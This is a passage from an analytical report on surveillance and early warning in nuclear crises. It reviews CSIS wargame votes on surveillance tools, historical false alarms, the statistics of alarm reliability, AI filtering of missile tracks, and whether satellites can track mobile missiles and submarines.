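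Players disagreed most about cyber operations. Some considered any intrusion into the adversary's networks highly escalatory, while others pointed out that states do this constantly without starting wars. Operations near the adversary's command systems alarmed players because nobody could explain how to collect intelligence from the conventional part of such a system without appearing to threaten the nuclear part. Policy teams tended to refuse these operations even when they badly needed to know what the adversary was deciding. If they allowed any action that would degrade what the adversary could see, they wanted it to be open and reversible. There was similar confusion in more recent CSIS wargames. Harding and Dickson report in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that US policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict.

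In the Korean exercises, by contrast, some players argued that North Korea had already resumed hostilities and probably assumed that the United States was targeting its nuclear command system. One said it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about North Korea's nuclear capabilities. Others considered adding malicious code, although the original proposal was only to collect information. These discussions were among the most heated in the exercises, and the votes were far from unanimous.

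Players were more willing to surveil North Korea's nuclear command system than China's. This is worrying if the study is right that states with small arsenals have the most reason to fear surveillance. Players seem to have thought more about how much harm the adversary could do to the United States than about how frightened it would be. They may also have reasoned that a war was already under way and that they had less to lose.

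### Technologists and officials

The technologists were consistently surprised by how cautious the policy teams were, and thought some of the teams' decisions irrational. Armed forces already used many of these tools in conventional wars, and the technologists judged each tool by how much information it could collect at an acceptable operational risk. They almost always advised against manned aircraft because a drone could collect nearly all the same information without endangering a pilot.

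The policy teams cared just as much about what each tool would signal. They wanted to know how China would interpret the launch of new satellites, and what China had meant by interfering with American ones. *When Is More Actually Less* (Hersman and Stadler, 2019) reports that policy players attached a message to nearly every action, often in ways the technologists had not foreseen. CSIS found that when policy teams decided whether to use surface drones, they weighed the value of a visible American presence against the chance of losing the vessel, and the information the drones would collect mattered little.

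Trust in the technology was another source of disagreement. The technologists were confident that their tools would work, while the policy teams assumed a higher chance of failure, even though CSIS had told them that everything on offer was feasible. CSIS attributes some of this difference to age and experience. Policy teams still approved AI analysis eight times out of nine, although Hersman and Stadler list AI among the technologies that players hesitated to trust. AI analysis may have been easier to accept because software that sorts data the United States already has does not cross anyone's border.

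Policy players also grew frustrated with how the technologists made their case. They asked what one tool would tell them that a less risky one would not, what it would cost and what they would have to give up. The technologists often could not answer clearly, partly because an invented scenario contains only so much detail, but real officials would probably ask the same questions.

Discussion with the technologists sometimes changed the policy teams' minds. The teams were initially sceptical of high-flying drones called pseudosatellites because they worried that everyone would see the drones go up, that they might violate airspace even at great height, and that an adversary could shoot them down. After the discussion, the teams approved all three proposals in the Taiwan scenario and two of three in the Korean one. Small satellites had a similar reception. The technologists wanted them as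 a backup for larger satellites, but the policy teams at first doubted that they would add much and feared they would give China more targets. CSIS did not hold a vote before these discussions, so it is unclear how many players changed their minds.

### Where the numbers disagree

Some figures in CSIS's text do not match its table. The text says that policy teams never approved manned aircraft in the Korean scenario, but the table lists one approval out of three. The chapter does not make clear which is right.

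The figures for undersea drones in the Korean scenario are also inconsistent. According to the text, policy teams approved three of four proposals for undersea nets, but the table lists only three proposals and one approval for undersea drones of every kind. The table may have left out the nets, since one in three is the rate the text gives for autonomous undersea drones alone. If so, the true total would be four of seven, or 57 percent. This would also explain why the text describes the approval rates for undersea and air drones as roughly similar, although the table lists them as 33 and 64 percent respectively.

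CSIS says that policy teams in the Taiwan scenario approved constellations of small satellites 75 percent of the time and satellites that follow another satellite's orbit 50 percent of the time. The table's figure for small satellites is six out of eight, which is also 75 percent. A combined figure for the two kinds would be lower, so the table either covers only the constellations or contains a mistake.

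None of this changes the overall picture much. Adding the missing nets to the Korean total leaves the approval rate at 69 percent. But the figures are less reliable as evidence about a particular tool, such as manned aircraft or undersea drones.

### What eight exercises can show

CSIS warns readers not to treat the results as data. It says it designed the exercises to inform discussion and teach the participants, not to produce replicable or quantifiable findings. It still reports percentages throughout the chapter, which makes the results look more reliable than they are.

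The small numbers make these results hard to interpret. Policy teams approved four of seven cyber proposals in the Taiwan scenario and all three in the Korean one, but this difference could be due to chance. If the seven approvals had fallen at random among the ten proposals, all three Korean proposals would have been approved 29 percent of the time, because 35 of the 120 ways to pick three proposals out of ten contain only approved ones. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the votes as independent. A single team cast several of them, and one persuasive player could have influenced them all. The 25 votes on air drones in the Korean scenario, for example, came from three teams.

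The exercises also don't show why the two scenarios produced different votes. North Korea was much weaker than China, and the Korean crisis was much further advanced, with troops already fighting. Either difference could have made players bolder. The players also differed, since the only session that CSIS lists as made up of senior experts used the Korean scenario.

The technologists also chose what to propose, so the approval rates exclude any tool they held back because they expected a refusal. A bolder technology team might have met with far more refusals.

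The most serious limitation is that everyone played the American side, so nobody playing China or North Korea responded to the surveillance that the policy teams approved. We can learn from the exercises what these Americans thought would be provocative, but not whether they were right. Nobody would have found out if a policy team had refused a harmless drone or approved a satellite that would have alarmed the other side.

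Other researchers have built wargames that allow firmer comparisons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports on a cyber and nuclear wargame with 580 players, nearly four times as many as CSIS had. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues observe that wargames have often been one-off exercises, built to explore a problem without rigorous data collection. That description fits the CSIS exercises well. Andrew Reddie, a co-author of the SIGNAL paper, also worked on the CSIS study.

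SIGNAL is an online game about conflict between nuclear-armed states. According to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, its designers wanted more players, from a wider range of backgrounds, who would have to face the consequences of their choices. In *Evidence of the unthinkable* (2023), Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, another author of the CSIS study, used experimental wargaming to examine whether nuclear weapons with tailored effects make conflict more dangerous. A similar experiment on surveillance could give some teams a drone and others a satellite, and let a second team decide how to respond.

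### How adversaries see surveillance

*The Way Ahead*, the conclusion of the CSIS study, acknowledges that decision-makers have few tools for understanding how adversaries view these technologies. Without such tools, players looked for clear boundaries such as international borders, which may reflect Western values more than the adversary's. Hersman and Stadler ask whether China would really mind American surveillance less in waters or airspace it had newly claimed than in territory that everyone recognises as Chinese. They suspect that China may not have worked out its own red lines for such new technologies.

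Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017) noted that the debate about inadvertent escalation had been almost entirely American, and Carnegie had teams from Russia and China examine the risk and compare their views with those of their countries' strategists. The CSIS study cites this work, but its exercises did not gather Russian or Chinese views in this way.

In a later CSIS paper, *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* (2021), Hersman and Younis argue that Russia and China will try to counter closer surveillance. China is enlarging its nuclear force, Russia is building weapons that can evade American sensors, and both are investing in ways to interfere with surveillance. Hersman and Younis conclude that pursuing "information dominance" could encourage an arms race and give adversaries a reason to strike first. General Atomics, which makes surveillance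 drones, helped pay for the paper, though its conclusions do little to promote them.

This is useful evidence of how governments behave over several years, but it is much less useful for predicting how they would react to a particular drone flight. Hersman and Younis mostly infer Russian and Chinese fears from the weapons the two countries build, and both countries could have other reasons for building them. They cite Putin, who attributed the new Russian weapons to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a dispute about missile defence.

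*Risks of Racing*, a later study by the same CSIS project, used expert workshops and historical sources to assess how Russia and China would respond to four possible American and British build-ups. It concludes that neither country is likely to give up its nuclear modernisation, partly for domestic reasons, though both may see some Western investments as more escalatory than others. The study deals with weapons, so it does not answer the question about surveillance.

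Some evidence suggests that the players misjudged satellites. They approved small satellites 12 times out of 14, apparently because a satellite does not violate anyone's airspace. But the space-industry outlet Payload reports that RAND, an American research institute, reviewed two decades of Chinese and Russian sources and found that they consistently described US military activity in space as threatening and hostile. This suggests that a launch during a crisis could look more aggressive in Beijing than it did to the policy teams, and that the diplomatic message they wanted to send with it might not have reassured anyone, though it doesn't mean China would attack a new constellation.

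### When caution leaves leaders blind

The exercises also led CSIS to conclude that fear of escalation could itself make escalation more likely, which its earlier research had not fully anticipated. If officials refuse tools because they seem provocative, they may miss preparations for an attack or misread a harmless move. They might also approve the tools but manage them so closely that operators can't use them well. Hersman and Stadler had already warned, after five of the eight exercises, that excessive caution could force leaders to "fly blind".

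In the Taiwan scenario, US commanders have lost some of their satellite images, and China is about to hold a live-fire exercise. If they cannot tell whether the exercise is cover for an invasion, they may send ships and aircraft forward in case it is. China would see them approaching and might conclude that the United States intended to attack first. Closer surveillance of the Chinese ports could show that no invasion fleet is assembling, but it might also cause alarm.

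Hersman and colleagues call the underlying problem "information inadequacy" and treat it, like an excess of information, as a possible threat to stability. The votes on undersea drones are perhaps their best evidence. Policy teams readily accepted nets that would passively monitor a chokepoint, but usually refused the autonomous drones, which could have gathered much more information. They were similarly reluctant to collect from command systems, even though doing so might have revealed the adversary's plans.

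But the exercises support only the first part of the argument, that players gave up information. They could not show whether this led to miscalculation, because none ran long enough or included an adversary. Some refusals may have been sensible, especially when the technologists could not say what a tool would add.

CSIS's main remedy is to familiarise officials with new tools before a crisis, and the discussions about pseudosatellites suggest that this could reduce unnecessary refusals. It is much less clear whether it would also help officials recognise a tool that the adversary does find threatening, since the technologists knew the tools best but paid the least attention to what using them would signal.

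## Judging whether an attack has begun

The CSIS players mostly argued about tools that would help leaders learn what an adversary is preparing before an attack. Early warning systems are meant to detect an attack once it has begun. Their satellites and radars are already in place, so nobody has to approve a mission, but officials have only minutes to decide whether to believe a report of an attack.

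### Why warning needs two kinds of sensor

American warning crews look for a radar track to confirm a satellite's report because sunlight can cause false alarms in an infrared sensor but not in a radar. Radars can give false alarms for other reasons. In October 1960, the new warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have shown no launches, but the United States did not yet have one in service.

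A traditional warning satellite loses sight of a missile once its engines stop, so only radar can follow the warheads after that. Radar works best against ballistic missiles because they fly high. Geometrically, a warhead 1,000 kilometres up rises above the horizon of a radar about 3,400 kilometres away. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, might fly at 50 kilometres, where the same radar could detect it only from about 800 kilometres away. At five kilometres a second, it would cover that distance in under three minutes. A cruise missile flying 100 metres above the sea would be detectable only from about 36 kilometres away, a distance it would cover in about the same time at subsonic speed.

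A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on a rocket, so a satellite would detect the launch much as usual. But radar might not confirm it until shortly before impact, and officials could not reliably predict the target until then because the vehicle can turn. A cruise missile is even harder to detect because its jet engine is much fainter than a rocket. Satellites may not detect it at all, and the first evidence could come from a radar close to the target. If officials required confirmation from two kinds of sensor in these cases, a real attack might arrive before they got it.

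Satellites in lower orbits could help by tracking the heat of the glide vehicle itself. The Space Force is planning ten medium-orbit satellites partly for this purpose, according to Collins (2026) in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review*. They would make a manoeuvring missile easier to follow, but the second report would then come from another infrared sensor rather than a radar.

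### American, Russian and Chinese warning in 2026

The United States is partway through replacing its warning satellites. In September 2026 it retired the last two from the Defense Support Program, which had launched its first satellite in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The main system in high orbit is now the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS). The launch of the first satellite to succeed it slipped to 2026 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*). SpaceWar's *Raytheon Hands Over Second Next-Gen OPIR Sensor for Space Force Missile Warning* reports that this satellite is complete, but its launch also depends on a rocket being available. The Vulcan rocket has been grounded since February 2026, and in October the Space Force moved a next-generation warning satellite to a Falcon Heavy (The Vanguard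 USA, 2026, *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX*).

The lower layers are also at an early stage. In March 2026, Collins reported that the first medium-orbit satellites would launch late that year and that delivery of the second batch of ten would begin in fiscal year 2029. In low orbit, the Space Development Agency had 63 satellites of its Tranche 1 network in place by July, according to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* (2026). That count includes satellites that relay data, so it is a poor guide to how many missiles the network could track.

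Russian land-based missiles would cross the Arctic on their way to the United States. The Space Force wants to drop two satellites planned for the region and rely on those in low and medium orbits. But ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities* reports that a House committee voted to restore $415 million for the two satellites. Combat Forces Command, which runs missile warning for the Space Force, has accepted a new long-range radar in Alaska for that mission. The radar can distinguish warheads from harmless objects travelling with them.

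Russia has a large network of warning radars but a weaker satellite system. Its older satellites had failed by early 2015, and Russia had no replacement in orbit until that November. It had launched six new ones by the end of 2022, though outside observers doubt that all still work. When the satellites miss a launch, Russian officers have to rely on radar alone, which is why Postol's estimate of their warning time for a submarine-launched missile is so short.

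China has been improving its early-warning system quickly. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, relays the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, says China probably added two of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025. The Pentagon also thinks large ground radars can probably corroborate the satellites' reports. Richter and Tom thought China probably lacked such a cross-check. The Pentagon's assessment is evidence that China now has one, but the assessment is tentative and doesn't show how well Chinese crews would use it.

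### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a large Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Someone had allowed data from a test scenario into the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected a launch. This took six or eight minutes, depending on the account. By then, fighters were in the air, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him.

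On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then 200, and the totals kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own displays showed no attack, and officers confirmed within minutes that the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD constantly sent out test messages listing zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had been replacing some zeros with twos. Engineers found the chip only after the fault recurred three days later.

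On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more, because sunlight was reflecting off high clouds at an angle its designers had not allowed for. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm after about five minutes. He later explained that five missiles seemed too few for a first strike and that he did not trust the new system. Roughly another quarter of an hour passed before the lack of radar detections showed he was right. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, use the case to illustrate the danger of relying on automated systems that are immature or poorly tested.

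On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and by most accounts his officers needed about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin was ever close to ordering a launch.

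A second kind of sensor would have helped more in some of the four cases than in others. It finally settled the 1983 alarm. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working properly, and the errors arose in the computers and communications links between the sensors and the screens. Officers discovered these errors by asking the sensor sites directly. In 1995 the rocket was real, so an infrared satellite in the right position would have confirmed the radar report. Officials can use two sensors to confirm that something is flying, but they still have to work out whether it is an attack.

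Advance notice of launches could prevent mistakes like the one in 1995, provided it reaches the crews. According to the Pentagon assessment that Korda describes, China has shown no interest in discussing such an arrangement with the United States.

### How much to believe an alarm

A calculation with invented figures shows why a very good sensor can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, then the chance that an alarm is real is:

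0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.0001 × (1 − *p*))

The top of this fraction is the chance of a correct alarm, and the bottom is the chance of any alarm. If the daily chance of attack is one in a million, there would be attacks on 100 out of 100 million days, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be right. The table shows how these numbers change under other assumptions.

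| Illustrative case, over 100 million days | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, daily chance of attack 1 in a million | 99 | 10,000 | 1 percent |
| One sensor, daily chance of attack 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | 9,990 | 91 percent |
| Two independent sensors agree, 1 in a million | 98 | 1 | 99 percent |
| Two sensors agree but a tenth of false alarms share a cause, 1 in a million | 98 | 1,001 | 9 percent |

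The first two rows have the same sensor and differ only in how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody can measure. An official who thinks war is close has good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but if that belief is wrong, the alarm will seem far more convincing than it should. The 1983 alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when Soviet relations with the United States were very bad.

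A second sensor helps enormously if its errors are independent of the first sensor's, because both would then give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if a tenth of false alarms have a cause that trips both sensors, both will report a false attack about once in 100,000 days, or about every 270 years. Under these assumptions, that is still ten times as often as a real attack occurs. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred had a shared cause, an alarm from both sensors would be right only about half the time.

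So it matters what the two sensors have in common. A satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, but they may send their reports through the same computer, as in 1979, or to the same exhausted crew. An adversary deceiving one sensor might also try to deceive the other. Requiring agreement also makes a real attack more likely to go unconfirmed. If each sensor misses 1 percent of attacks, the two will fail to agree on about 2 percent.

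### What AI could add

Most of the work on AI for launch detection aims to reduce false tracks, which are signals that a computer wrongly identifies as a moving missile. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that Space Force personnel tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators have to sort through these signals, and hardly any would lead to a warning of nuclear attack. But each takes up attention, and new satellites will probably increase their number. John Stengel, a manager at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the trade outlet C4ISRNet that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

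Northrop Grumman's software uses machine learning to compare features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude with those of known missiles. Sodders reported that in a test on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event. At that rate, an operator would still face about 240 false tracks for each real one.

The perfect record on real events is also limited evidence, because the test may have included few of them. If its mix of tracks matched that of ordinary operations, only about 83 were real. Software that wrongly discards about 3.5 percent of real events would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing such a test without an error. The result would be stronger if the test included a larger share of real launches.

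It is unclear what the software does with a track it rejects. Sodders wrote that it would reduce the number of false events presented to operators. Stengel said it would flag a track that did not look like a real missile but leave the decision to the operator. Filtering out rejected tracks saves operators more work, but a mistake could go unnoticed. Flagging them keeps the evidence in front of the operator, who may still accept the label without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias.

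Northrop Grumman expected to deliver the software in early 2025, and Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would enter operational use that year. The Space Force does not appear to have announced that it accepted the software. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026), Agahi still described it as software the company had been developing in 2024 and treated its success as an open question.

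In the invented example, cutting one sensor's false alarms by 80 percent would raise the chance that an alarm is right from 1 percent to about 5 percent. That helps, but adding a second independent sensor would raise it to 99 percent. If the two sensors shared a tenth of their false alarms, a filter that removed only the unshared ones would leave the chance at about 9 percent. A filter that also removed 80 percent of the shared ones would raise it to about 33 percent.

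Software that recognises faults might therefore be more useful than software that only clears the screen. Agahi suggests using AI to find unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate broken equipment or unreliable data. This could catch some of the errors that make two sensors agree when they shouldn't. The software need not be very sophisticated, since a simple check on whether the number of missiles made sense could have caught the 1980 fault.

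Agahi also proposes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This would probably have helped in 1983, when there was no plume. It would have been less useful in 1995, when the rocket caused alarm because it resembled a known missile. A signature can help identify a missile, but it does not show why someone launched it. Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

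AI cannot make two sources independent, and it may make them less so if the same program processes both, because one software error could then affect both reports. The Space Force's new ground system, FORGE, is intended to handle data from warning satellites in high, medium and low orbits. Space Operations Command accepted its main data-processing software in September 2025, and the contractor SciTec says the system uses AI and machine learning. Sharing a ground system should make it easier to combine the satellites' data and follow a missile from one sensor to the next. But reports from three satellites should not count as three independent confirmations if they all pass through FORGE. The ground radars and direct calls to the sites remain valuable partly because they can bypass FORGE. Space Systems Command also accepted new mobile ground stations for SBIRS in April 2025, which could provide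 another route if they do not run the same software.

AI also can't learn from data on a real nuclear attack, because no missile-warning system has ever observed one. Su and colleagues point out that even nuclear crises have been too rare to provide much training data. Developers have plenty of data on test launches and on conventional missiles fired in wars, which should be enough to teach software what a single launch looks like. For a large attack, they have to rely on simulations, and a real attacker could behave differently. Petrov's belief that an attack would involve more than five missiles was also an untested assumption, although it led him to the right answer.

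The most ambitious current plan is the Pentagon's proposed "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit wants it to combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports, and to display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst or trigger automated steps. The plan is still only a request to companies, with responses due by 24 September 2026. It covers missile defence and threats in space, and the article does not say that it would feed into nuclear warning systems.

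If such a system did support nuclear warning, officials would need to know what its confidence scores meant. A score of 99 percent could mean high confidence that the software has detected a missile, or a 99 percent probability that a nuclear attack is under way. That probability depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, as the example shows. If the score also draws on intelligence reports, officials could count the same evidence twice. If a report about an adversary's preparations has already raised the score for an ambiguous track, an official who has read the report should not treat the score as separate confirmation.

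Very little public evidence shows how automated warning compares with experienced crews. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a military public-affairs profile, says that one operator beat the automation at a task every time. It doesn't describe the task or say how many times she tried it, so it shows at most that some automation in use can be worse than a skilled person.

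### Does faster warning give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to shorten the steps before leaders make a decision. Su and colleagues note that faster processing could reveal an attack sooner and leave more time to respond. An older Fox News report, *New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster*, described FORGE in similar terms. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire said AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and detection, but insisted that the launch decision must stay with the president.

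On Blair's timeline, instant analysis could save at most the roughly three minutes between the satellite's detection and the warning crews' assessment at minute four. Sensor software would do little to shorten the calls and briefing that follow, and it could not make the missiles visible to radar sooner. Any time saved would therefore come at the beginning, when the president would have only the satellite report.

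Those minutes could still be valuable if officials used them to check the warning. In 1979 it took six to eight minutes to show that the attack was not real. If software had sorted the sensor data in seconds, the crew might have spent more of that time calling the sites. But if the software had only passed the alarm on faster, the president might have heard about it before anyone discovered the error.

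The opposing view is that governments will use the time to launch on warning. Su and colleagues warn that AI also speeds up decision-making, and that fear of falling behind could push a state towards such a policy. Earlier improvements in warning had pushed the United States in that direction by the 1970s, and China now seems to be doing the same. The Pentagon believes that China's satellites and radars would probably allow it to launch a counterstrike before incoming warheads detonate. This gives Chinese leaders a new option, but they would have to decide within minutes whether to use it, whereas without it they could wait to see whether the attack was real.

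The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that militaries will use AI to predict launches and try to stop them, so escalation could begin before any missile is launched. Neither an infrared satellite nor a warning radar could confirm such a prediction, since there would be no plume or warhead to detect. The article's tone is openly alarmist and it offers little evidence about how reliable the predictions are, but this objection holds even if they are fairly reliable.

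Both sides could be right about different governments, because faster analysis gives commanders spare time that they can use either to check or to act sooner. The record of the 1970s supports the pessimists, but at that time the United States feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy its land-based missiles.

Exercises could provide better evidence. Researchers could give some warning crews the new software and others the old, mix false alarms with simulated attacks, and include faults that affect two sensors at once. They would need to measure how often each group was wrong and how long it took to discover a mistake, as well as how fast it reported. They could then pass the crews' reports to people playing the president and advisers, to see whether earlier warning led them to ask more questions or just to decide sooner.

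Evidence from actual operations would be more convincing. Warning centres could compare how long crews took to resolve false alarms before and after they adopted new software, though they are unlikely to publish those records. It would also help to know whether crews still have until minute four to give their assessment. If commanders made that deadline earlier when the software arrived, the crews would have gained no extra time to check.

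## Finding and tracking missiles and submarines

A warning satellite can detect a missile only after launch. A government that wants to know earlier whether an adversary is preparing to fire, or wants the option of destroying the weapons first, has to find them on land or at sea. Satellites can map silos in peacetime because silos don't move. Mobile missiles, which travel on large trucks called launchers, and ballistic missile submarines are much harder to find, which is the main reason states have them.

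### How to find a launcher

The search usually begins with a cue about where to look. Satellites might detect launchers leaving a garrison or locate the source of a radio transmission, or a hidden roadside sensor might pick up the vibrations of a heavy vehicle. Analysts then have to get an image of the area, recognise the launcher among other vehicles and follow it when it moves.

Ordinary cameras in orbit need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that over land these conditions hold about 30 percent of the time. An attacker would also want to see every nuclear base at once. Fetter and Sankaran checked 2021 weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

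Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's motion to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives a detailed image of the ground, and it works best on parked launchers. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the object reflecting it is moving. It loses a launcher that stops, so the satellites have to switch to imaging in time to keep track of it. The Doppler method is also difficult from orbit. A satellite travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second and a launcher at perhaps 11 metres a second, so the launcher's shift is tiny compared with the shift caused by the satellite's own motion.

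Software then has to recognise the launcher. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program that mistook only one in 10,000 ordinary vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies roughly a million other vehicles for each launcher, which is plausible for China but probably far too high for North Korea, where there is little traffic.

Once analysts have found a launcher, they must keep checking its position because it can move. The table assumes that it drives at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, and that a nuclear warhead would destroy it anywhere within three kilometres. The warhead numbers are minimums, because the areas of destruction would have to overlap to leave no gaps.

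| Time out of sight | Distance it could travel | Area it could be in | Minimum warheads to cover the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 square km | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 310 square km | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 square km | 45 |

The area grows with the square of the time, so a gap six times as long makes the area 36 times as large. Roads would usually confine the launcher to part of the circle.

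Even perfect tracking up to the moment of attack might not be enough to destroy a mobile launcher. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) notes that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals for guidance. A launcher that kept moving during the flight could therefore be 20 kilometres away when the warhead landed. An attacker would do better with missiles based nearby, or with aircraft that could search again when they arrived.

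### The dispute over mobile missiles

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology has since made it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal.

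Press's later chapter estimates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985, and would have about a 96 percent chance with today's guidance, assuming the same warhead yield and silo strength. For mobile missiles, Press relies on trends instead. Sensors have become more varied and sharper, drones can watch a site continuously, and AI can pick out moving targets from masses of data.

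In a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald (2021) modelled how radar satellites could track mobile missile launchers. He simulated constellations of satellites, estimated how often they would detect launchers, and planned attacks on a large nuclear force and a smaller one. He found that tracking would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The satellites were also vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so he thought they were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

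An older official estimate also suggests that continuous coverage is hard. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites, which would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising this to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites.

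The cost estimate is the part of this case most likely to go out of date. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each surveys about a hundredth as much ground as one of the radars in the 2007 study, so matching the coverage of 21 of those would take about 2,100 small satellites. These would cost $11 billion to $21 billion before launch, which the United States or China could easily afford. But even with the same coverage, their smaller antennas would be worse at distinguishing a slow truck from the ground behind it.

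Countermeasures are a more lasting problem for the attacker. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a crew could park under cover whenever a radar was due overhead. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for every real one. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) criticises earlier scholarship mainly for implicitly assuming that crews will operate their launchers badly.

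Press replies that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns, and that programs will become harder to fool as they train on more data. But this depends on having the right data, which the adversary may not reveal. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may never practise with its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker's software might first encounter them on the day of the attack.

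Some Chinese scholars have questioned whether their own country's missiles would survive a nuclear attack. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track the DF-31 missile persistently, but concluded that the missiles might still not survive an attack by an arsenal as large as America's. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984, and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010. In every case, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured.

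These findings are easier to reconcile with MacDonald's if we distinguish a surprise attack from an attack during a crisis. Pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* observes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where an attacker wouldn't need to track them. An attacker would need to track them once their owner became alarmed and sent them out. That is the more likely situation in a nuclear crisis, so MacDonald's work is the better guide to what an attacker could do then.

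China has also enlarged its force since 2010. In a talk on the same model, Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level. The Center for a New American Security ran two tabletop exercises on a war over Taiwan in 2022 and found that a larger and more varied arsenal made China's second-strike force more survivable (Prawdzik, 2023, in *Wargame Report*).

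North Korea is in a weaker position because it is a small country with few long-range launchers, and drones can look into part of it from outside its airspace. But Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* notes that the country's newer solid-fuel missiles don't need the fuel trucks that help satellites spot older ones, and that it can now build its own large launchers. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korean missiles, asked in Inside Science whether the United States could reliably combine all its satellite data and deliver it in time to act on it.

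### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. If a searcher loses a submarine moving at a quiet five knots, a day later the submarine could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of its last known position, an area of roughly 155,000 square kilometres. A searcher therefore has to detect submarines at long range or stay close behind them.

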